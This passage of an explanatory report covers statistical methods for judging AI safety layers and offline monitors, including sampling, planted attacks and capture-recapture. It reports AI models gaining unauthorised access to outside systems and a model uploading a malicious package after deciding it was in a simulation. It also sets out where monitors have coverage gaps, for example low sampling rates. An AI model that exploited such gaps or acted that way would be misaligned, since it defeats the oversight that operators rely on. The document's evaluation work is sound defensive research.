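One large group can ruin a sample for that second purpose. In the invented June log, a single faulty instruction caused 500 of the 1,000 blocks, and the other 500 came from separate sessions. If all the blocks in a group share the same label, half of the precision figure depends on whether the blocks caused by that one instruction were correct. The effective sample size is then the square of the total number of blocks divided by the sum of the squared group sizes, or 1,000² / (500² + 500), which is about 4.

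*AgentGuard* (2026) tests a guardrail for Claude Code on 100 tasks, and its counts imply three runs of each. The guardrail reduced the share of runs with abnormal behaviour by 42.3 percentage points. The paper treats each task as a group and reports an interval of 33.0 to 51.7 points. If all the runs had been independent, the interval would have been about 35 to 50 points.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) uses a classifier to find written security rules for Claude Code that the program's built-in controls could enforce. Two annotators independently labelled 180 items without seeing the classifier's verdicts, and the classifier's precision was 89.4 percent. The paper also groups related items, in this case by software project, which gives an interval of 81.6 to 95.8 percent, about as wide as 70 independent flagged items would give.

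Grouping matters just as much when there are no errors. Software developer Simon Willison (2026) cites a test in which none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models running in auto mode succeeded, though he would like to see more independent confirmation. By the rule of three, 720 independent attempts would put the success rate below about 0.4 percent. But the attempts used only 72 scenarios, and if every attempt at the same scenario has the same result, the limit is about 4 percent. We can't tell from the data which limit is closer to the truth, because we can't estimate a correlation when every result is the same.

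*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) reports that a safety layer blocked none of 10,000 harmless messages in each category, which gives an upper Wilson limit of 0.038 percent on its false-positive rate. However, a program generated the messages from templates with only hundreds of variants per category. If a category had 300 different harmless messages, and the layer always gives the same message the same result, the 10,000 cases count as 300 and the limit is 1.3 percent. Metere acknowledges that the test shows how the layer handles the patterns it was built for, not how well it generalises.

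The usual correction for grouped data may not be enough in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with groups of related questions and found that the standard adjusted interval still contained the true score too rarely. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

### Choosing when to stop and what to report

An operator can also get a misleading figure by checking its results repeatedly and stopping when the figure is high enough. Suppose a layer's true precision is 92 percent. If the operator checks once, after reviewers have labelled 100 blocks, the measured precision will be 96 percent or higher about 9 percent of the time. If it checks after 25, 50, 75 and 100 blocks, and stops as soon as the figure reaches 96 percent, the chance of getting such a figure rises to about 45 percent. The operator can avoid this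 by fixing the sample size in advance or by using a method designed for repeated checks.

Choosing the best period has a similar effect. If the same operator labels 100 blocks every month, there is a 68 percent chance that at least one month in a year will show 96 percent or more. An interval around that month's figure would be too optimistic, because it doesn't account for the eleven other months the operator could have chosen.

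Developers also look repeatedly when they improve a layer and test it again on the same cases. Fokou's layer reached its published 98.9 percent only after Fokou closed gaps in its rules that the tests had revealed and added 17 detection patterns. This is a normal way to develop a layer, but the 280 attacks are no longer a fresh sample, so an interval around 277 of 280 would understate the uncertainty about new attacks.

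The small-sample problem is worse for subgroups. One of Fokou's nine attack categories has only five cases. The layer blocked all five, but the true share of such attacks that get through could be as high as 43 percent. In the stress test of auto mode, the 25 percent recall for restarting services is based on one block out of four unsafe actions, with an interval from 5 to 70 percent. A developer who checks many subgroups will also find some that look unusually good or bad by chance.

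*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tests how often Claude models reject faulty software changes and how often they wrongly reject correct ones. The second rate rests on 35 correct changes, and the paper warns that its intervals are wide. It treats only three comparisons as formal tests and says that its subgroups of 23 and 32 changes "are not tests". It also uses 20 repeat reviews to measure how often the same model changes its verdict on the same code. The paper says that 20 repeats can only show that this rate is below about 16 percent, which matches the upper Wilson limit for no changed verdicts in 20 repeats.

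### When the layer or the traffic changes

An operator can't always get a larger sample by waiting. Suppose version 12 of a layer makes 250 blocks in a month, and 240 are correct. The interval is 92.8 to 97.8 percent. If version 13 replaces it the next month, the operator can never collect the 370 blocks needed to estimate version 12's precision to within 2 points. Adding version 13's blocks would narrow the interval, but the figure would no longer measure version 12. A silent update to the underlying model causes the same problem, and the log may still show the same policy version.

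An old sample can also become less relevant as new users arrive. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. Another 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's employees would narrow the interval around the 0.4 percent, but measuring how often the classifier blocks current users' harmless actions would take a fresh sample of those users' actions.

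## Estimating recall when missed cases are not in the log

Labelling more interventions makes a precision figure more exact but provides no information about recall, even if reviewers label the whole log correctly. To estimate recall, an operator needs evidence about harmful cases outside the log, which it can get by sampling the allowed traffic, planting harmful cases of its own, testing the layer on known incidents or comparing what two layers detect.

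### Verification bias

Medical researchers have a similar problem with screening tests. Patients usually get a biopsy or another definitive examination after a positive result, but often not after a negative one. A study that counts only the examined patients will overstate the share of sick people that the test detects, an error statisticians call verification bias.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients test positive and 900 test negative. Doctors examine all 100 positives and find that 80 are sick. They also examine 90 of the negatives, chosen at random, and find that 2 are sick.

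| | Examined patients only | All patients, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested positive | 80 | 80 |
| Sick, tested negative | 2 | 20 |
| Healthy, tested positive | 20 | 20 |
| Healthy, tested negative | 88 | 880 |
| Recall | 98 percent | 80 percent |
| False-positive rate | 19 percent | 2 percent |

The right-hand column uses the correction from Begg and Greenes's *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (1983). They find the share of sick people separately among examined positives and examined negatives, apply each share to everyone with that test result, and calculate recall from the estimated totals. Here, 2 of the 90 examined negatives are sick, which gives an estimate of 20 sick patients among all 900 negatives.

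The correction assumes that the decision to examine a patient depends only on the test result and other recorded information. If doctors examine the patients who tested negative but look unwell, and nobody records how they looked, the correction will overstate how many sick people the test missed. An operator would likewise overstate the number of missed harmful actions if it reviewed allowed actions only after a user complained and then applied the share of harmful ones to all allowed traffic.

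An intervention log is the extreme case, in which nobody examines any of the actions the layer allowed. Every harmful case that reviewers know about is one the layer caught, so recall among the verified cases is 100 percent for any layer that catches at least one harmful case. The correction can't fix this, because it requires the share of harmful cases among examined allowed actions, and no allowed actions were examined.

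### Sampling the allowed traffic

Lawyers who use software to find relevant documents for a lawsuit often read a random sample of the documents it rejected to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. They call this an elusion test, and it works equally well on actions that a safety layer allowed.

Suppose a layer checks 1,000,000 actions and blocks 1,000, of which 960 are harmful, so its precision is 96 percent. Reviewers then label a random 3,000 of the 999,000 allowed actions and find 3 harmful ones, or 0.1 percent. Applying that rate to all the allowed actions gives about 1,000 missed, so

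recall = 960 / (960 + 999) = 49 percent

A developer could truthfully report that 96 percent of blocks were correct and that 99.9 percent of allowed actions were harmless, even though the layer missed half of the harmful actions. Those missed actions make up only 0.1 percent of allowed actions because the layer allowed so many.

The estimate is also very uncertain because it depends on three cases. The 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval for 3 in 3,000 is 0.02 to 0.29 percent, or between about 200 and 2,900 missed actions, so recall could be from about 25 to 82 percent. Even if the sample had contained no harmful actions, the upper bound from the rule of three would be 0.1 percent, and recall could be as low as about 49 percent.

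To show that recall is at least 90 percent, the operator must show that the layer missed no more than 107 harmful actions. That takes a random sample of about 28,000 allowed actions with nothing harmful in it. Even a layer with 95 percent recall would pass this test only about a quarter of the time, because it misses about 50 harmful actions and the sample will usually include at least one of them. A fairer test would use a larger sample and allow it to contain a few harmful actions.

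Reviewers' mistakes can easily cause large errors in the recall estimate. If they wrongly label 1 in 1,000 harmless actions as harmful, they will report about three missed actions in a sample of 3,000 even when the layer missed nothing. The operator can have a second panel recheck these apparent misses quickly because there are so few. Harmful actions that the reviewers overlook are harder to find because they could be anywhere among the other 2,997. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful actions they read, the three they found imply about six in the sample, and estimated recall falls to about 32 percent.

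A sample of single actions also misses some harm, because a long cyberattack can consist of requests that each look harmless. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has detected several real attacks only by looking across many requests over time, and is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days partly for this reason. To estimate recall for such attacks, an operator would have to sample whole sessions or accounts, which requires having kept that data.

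### Sampling some groups more heavily

In a simple random sample, reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless actions. They can often learn more from the same number of labels if the operator takes a stratified sample and weights the results by the size of each group.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* is a good example of this method, although it classifies written instructions rather than interventions. It takes 4,661 candidate instructions from 481 public CLAUDE.md files, in which developers tell Claude Code how to behave. A language model marked 870 as security rules and the other 3,791 as unrelated to security. It also divided the 870 by whether one of Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce them. Two security practitioners then blindly labelled 60 instructions from each of the three groups.

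The model had a precision of 89.4 percent and an estimated recall of 67.2 percent, with an interval from 52.3 to 86.7 percent. These figures imply that about 6 of the 60 instructions sampled from the "unrelated" group were security rules. Each sampled instruction represents about 63 in the full group, so the 6 represent about 380 missed rules, compared with about 780 that the model found. Without this weighting, recall would appear to be about 95 percent.

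The interval for recall is wide because the estimate depends heavily on those 6 instructions. One more or one fewer would move the estimate by 3 to 4 points. The precision estimate uses the 120 labelled instructions that the model had marked as security rules, and its interval is less than half as wide.

The 67.2 percent also leaves out rules that never reached the model, which received only lines and sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not". To measure what this filter missed, a practitioner read 50 complete files and found 95 security rules, of which the filter had picked up 66.3 percent. If the model recognises 67.2 percent of those, the whole process finds about 45 percent of security rules. A safety layer's recall needs the same adjustment when some traffic bypasses the layer.

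A safety layer's score is a convenient way to group actions. The table divides the 999,000 allowed actions from the earlier example by score, for a layer that blocks at 0.80. Reviewers label 1,000 actions from each group.

| Score | Allowed actions | Harmful actions in the sample | Each one represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.79 | 9,000 | 60 | 9 | 540 |
| 0.20 to 0.49 | 90,000 | 2 | 90 | 180 |
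| Below 0.20 | 900,000 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

The estimate is 720 missed actions and a recall of 57 percent. But finding a single harmful action in the sample from the lowest group would have added 900 to the estimated misses and reduced estimated recall to 37 percent. The operator has learned a lot about borderline actions, where a sample of 1,000 covers a ninth of the group, but very little about low-scoring ones, where any misses would be the layer's most confident errors.

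It should therefore label more of the low-scoring actions. The most efficient sample size for each group is proportional to

group size × √( *h*(1 − *h*) )

where *h* is the share of harmful actions in the group. Suppose the layer really missed 1,000 actions, of which 280 scored below 0.20. The best plan would then spend about 72 percent of the 3,000 labels on that group. The standard error of the estimated number of misses would be about 400, compared with 520 for equal samples and 580 for a simple random sample. This is as good as doubling the size of the simple random sample. The operator doesn't know *h* in advance, but a small pilot sample can provide a rough guess.

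### Planted attacks

An operator can plant harmful cases and count how many the layer stops, instead of searching for rare real ones. Anthropic did this by putting a dangerous command into each of 1,053 coding sessions. Planting makes it easy to collect many positives, which narrows the interval around the recall estimate. If a layer catches 450 of 500 planted attacks, its recall on attacks of that kind is 90 percent, with an interval of 87 to 92 percent. The elusion test gave a much wider interval, 25 to 82 percent, even though reviewers labelled 3,000 actions.

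The narrower interval applies only to attacks that resemble the planted ones. Suppose a layer catches 95 percent of obvious attacks and 30 percent of subtle ones. If 80 percent of planted attacks are obvious but only 20 percent of real attacks are, measured recall is 82 percent and actual recall is 43 percent. Planting more attacks with the same mix would narrow the interval around 82 percent without correcting the estimate.

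*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) shows how much measured recall can depend on where the test cases come from. One of the safety layers it tests has 174 fixed rules, each of which searches the text of an agent's proposed action for a pattern. The layer's developers had tuned or patched the rules using two of the three sets of test cases. Those two sets contain 473 actions that a layer should block, and the rules missed 29 of them, so recall was 94 percent. The third set covers areas that the rules don't target, such as cloud identity and databases. It contains 87 actions that a layer should block, and the rules missed 46 of them, so recall was 47 percent.

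Test cases can also contain clues that real attacks lack. Each action in Yang's data came with a description written by a person, and 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a word that revealed the action was harmful, so Yang hid the descriptions from the language models under test. An invented company name or a request unrelated to the rest of the session might similarly reveal a planted attack in live traffic.

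An operator can make planted attacks more realistic by adapting harmful actions that reviewers found in its own traffic and inserting them into real sessions. It can then mix planted and real cases and ask people who have seen neither to tell them apart. If they can do so easily, the layer may be able to as well. But planted attacks can't include methods nobody has thought of, and a fixed set doesn't adapt to the layer the way a determined attacker would.

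Red-teaming can provide similar evidence if the operator keeps a record of it. When Anthropic searched the contractor chats that its biological-weapons classifiers had not protected, the search flagged 378 red-teaming transcripts. If Anthropic knows the total number of red-teaming transcripts with harmful content, it can divide 378 by that total to estimate the search's recall on such transcripts. Recall would be excellent if the total were 400 but poor if it were 4,000.

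### Known incidents

Real incidents avoid the realism problem, but operators usually know of very few. When Anthropic widened its search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, it first scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. Anthropic reports that the search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

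Finding four out of four incidents is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the search had a recall of *r* and its successes were independent, it would find all four with probability *r*⁴. Setting this to 5 percent gives

*r* = 0.05^(1/4) = 0.47

so the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on recall is only about 47 percent. The search would have to find 29 out of 29 known incidents to raise the bound to 90 percent.

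Even the 47 percent figure depends on treating the four incidents as a random sample of all such incidents, which they clearly aren't. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, and in each one a configuration mistake gave the model internet access. An earlier scan had already found three of them, so those three were probably easier to find than the average incident. The search also could not find harm in transcripts that had none of the signs the initial scan looked for.

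Anthropic also used the incidents to test its safety layers. The auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents the company studied in depth, which gives an interval for recall of 21 to 94 percent. New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact caught all the incidents except the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to treat the upload as having no real consequences.

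The explanation for that miss is more useful than the percentage because it suggests that these monitors may miss other cases in which a model rationalizes its actions as harmless. The operator can plant attacks of this kind to measure how often that happens. Once developers have fixed a monitor to catch a particular incident, though, catching it again is no longer evidence of recall on new ones.

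### Comparing two layers

If two layers check the same traffic, an operator can use the overlap between their detections to estimate how many harmful cases both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch another batch. If 60 percent of the marked fish turn up in the later batch, that batch probably contains about 60 percent of all the fish in the lake.

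Suppose layer A correctly flags 100 harmful actions, layer B correctly flags 80, and 60 of these are the same. B caught 60 of A's 100 detections, so its recall is about 60 percent. Its 80 detections are then about 60 percent of all harmful actions:

total = 100 × 80 / 60 = 133

The two layers found 120 different harmful actions between them, so about 13 escaped both. Estimated recall is 75 percent for A and 90 percent for the two layers together. A standard formula for sampling error gives a range of about 123 to 144 for the total number of harmful actions.

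This method requires both layers to check every action. If A blocks an action before B checks it, B cannot detect it, so the operator should run at least one of them in shadow mode. Reviewers also have to remove false positives first, since they would distort the counts.

The method also assumes that a harmful action missed by A is no more likely than any other to be missed by B. Suppose another 67 harmful actions use a trick that neither layer can recognise. The three counts stay the same, and the estimate is still 133, but the true total is 200. A's recall is 50 percent rather than 75, and the two layers together catch 60 percent rather than 90. When layers tend to miss the same cases, the estimated total is too small and recall looks too high. When they tend to catch different cases, the estimated total is too large and recall looks too low. A layer that checks only file deletions and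 one that checks only outgoing emails would have no detections in common, and the formula would divide by zero.

#### Rules and language models

Yang tested whether safety layers miss the same actions, using the 174 fixed rules and several language models that judge an action from its text. Because all 560 harmful actions are labeled, we can compare what capture-recapture would have estimated with what the layers actually missed. The counts in the table are derived from Yang's miss rates, which were 13.4 percent for the rules and 10.5 percent for each of the two language models.

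| Layers compared | Caught by both | Caught by only one | Estimated number missed by both | Actual number missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a Claude Opus judge | 433 | 120 | 8 | 7 |
| Claude Opus and Claude Haiku judges | 471 | 60 | 2 | 29 |

The estimate is almost exactly right for the rules and the language model, but it misses nearly all of the errors shared by the two language models. An operator that compared only those two models would conclude that together they caught 99.6 percent of harmful actions, when the true figure was 94.8 percent.

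Yang expresses the same difference as a number of equivalent independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. Two layers with independent errors count as 2. The rules and the Opus judge count as 2.1, while the two language models count as only 1.3. Using models from different companies helped little, in line with Kohli's finding that nine language models were worth about two independent judges.

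Shared errors could arise because the models reason alike or because some cases are hard for any layer. Yang's data can't separate the two explanations. Difficulty accounted for 32 to 54 percent of the excess shared misses, depending on how Yang measured it. An operator could run capture-recapture separately on easy and hard cases to remove some of the bias, but has no reliable way to know how much would remain.

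Comparing a rule-based layer with a language model is therefore the better choice, but Yang doesn't claim that their errors are independent. None of the four pairs of rules and language-model judges passed a formal test of independence planned before the final data collection. The rules and models also shared more of their misses on a set of actions from another team, where every layer missed most cases. The study didn't include attackers who adapted to the layers. Someone who knows the rules can write a command that avoids all of them and also try to mislead the language model.

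The overlap also determines whether improving one layer improves the whole system. Adding rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.4 to 10.0 percent. However, for every group of three language models, the improved rules caught no more of the harmful actions that all three models had missed than the original rules did. Reporting the rule layer's higher recall as a gain for the whole system would therefore be wrong, so an operator should estimate the recall of all its layers together as well as separately.

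In all of these figures, an action counts as caught if the layer sends it to a person for review. One model, GPT-5.5, sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to review. Its recall drops from 98.6 percent to 90.2 percent if those 47 don't count as caught. Whether a referral prevents harm depends on what the reviewer does, which Yang didn't test.

### How developers evaluate offline monitors

Offline monitors read records of what agents have done and flag suspicious ones for people to investigate. They can't prevent the actions, but they can help an operator respond sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI use synthetic attacks to test the monitors that cover their own internal AI use. Synthetic attacks are records written to contain the kind of harmful behaviour that the monitors should detect. They are a form of planted positive, so the test results depend on how realistic the attacks are.

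GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticises how both companies report their results. Anthropic reports how often a monitor flags a synthetic attack, but not how often the attack reaches a human reviewer after later filtering. A filter can discard correct flags, as Anthropic's second filtering stage did, so the monitor's recall can be much higher than the recall of the whole process.

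The recall of the whole process is the product of four shares:

recall = share monitored × share flagged × share that passes the filters × share that reviewers recognise

Each share after the first covers only the harmful cases that reached that step. If the operator monitors 25 percent of harmful runs, the monitor flags 90 percent of those, the filters keep half of the flagged runs, and reviewers recognise 80 percent of what they read, then the process detects 9 percent of harmful runs. A developer that published only the 90 percent figure would greatly overstate its chances of finding a problem.

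GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of AI output they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also asks them to report the delay between an attack and its detection, because a monitor that finds every attack a month later has perfect recall but may be too late to limit the damage.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives coverage rates for different kinds of internal traffic. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor reads only the model's output. It covers all output with extended reasoning from common agent systems and 5 percent of other such output that shows signs of tool use. A second monitor also reads the prompt and sees roughly half of the text from common agent systems. These rates strongly affect recall, since the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all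 happened in traffic that the second monitor samples at 0.2 percent. If a run contains 100 revealing tool calls and the monitor samples each one independently at that rate, it has only an 18 percent chance of seeing any of them.

Anthropic also uses red-teaming to look for weaknesses that its synthetic attacks may not cover. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Red-teaming can prove that a gap exists, but it doesn't produce a recall figure, because the tester deliberately looks for attacks that work. Readers also need to know how much of the system the testers attacked. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a clarification that the red-teaming had covered only one key component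 of the monitoring system.

OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every record that employees had independently flagged. A capture-recapture estimate with employees as the other layer therefore gives the monitor a recall of 100 percent. But GovAI points out that this result means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. A monitor could then flag everything employees flag and still miss most subtle sabotage.

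Anthropic announced on 31 August that, since the period its August report describes, it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. Monitoring should now cover a larger share of harmful runs, but the newly covered traffic may contain different kinds of behaviour, so Anthropic can't assume that the monitors will flag the same share of harmful runs there as in its earlier tests.
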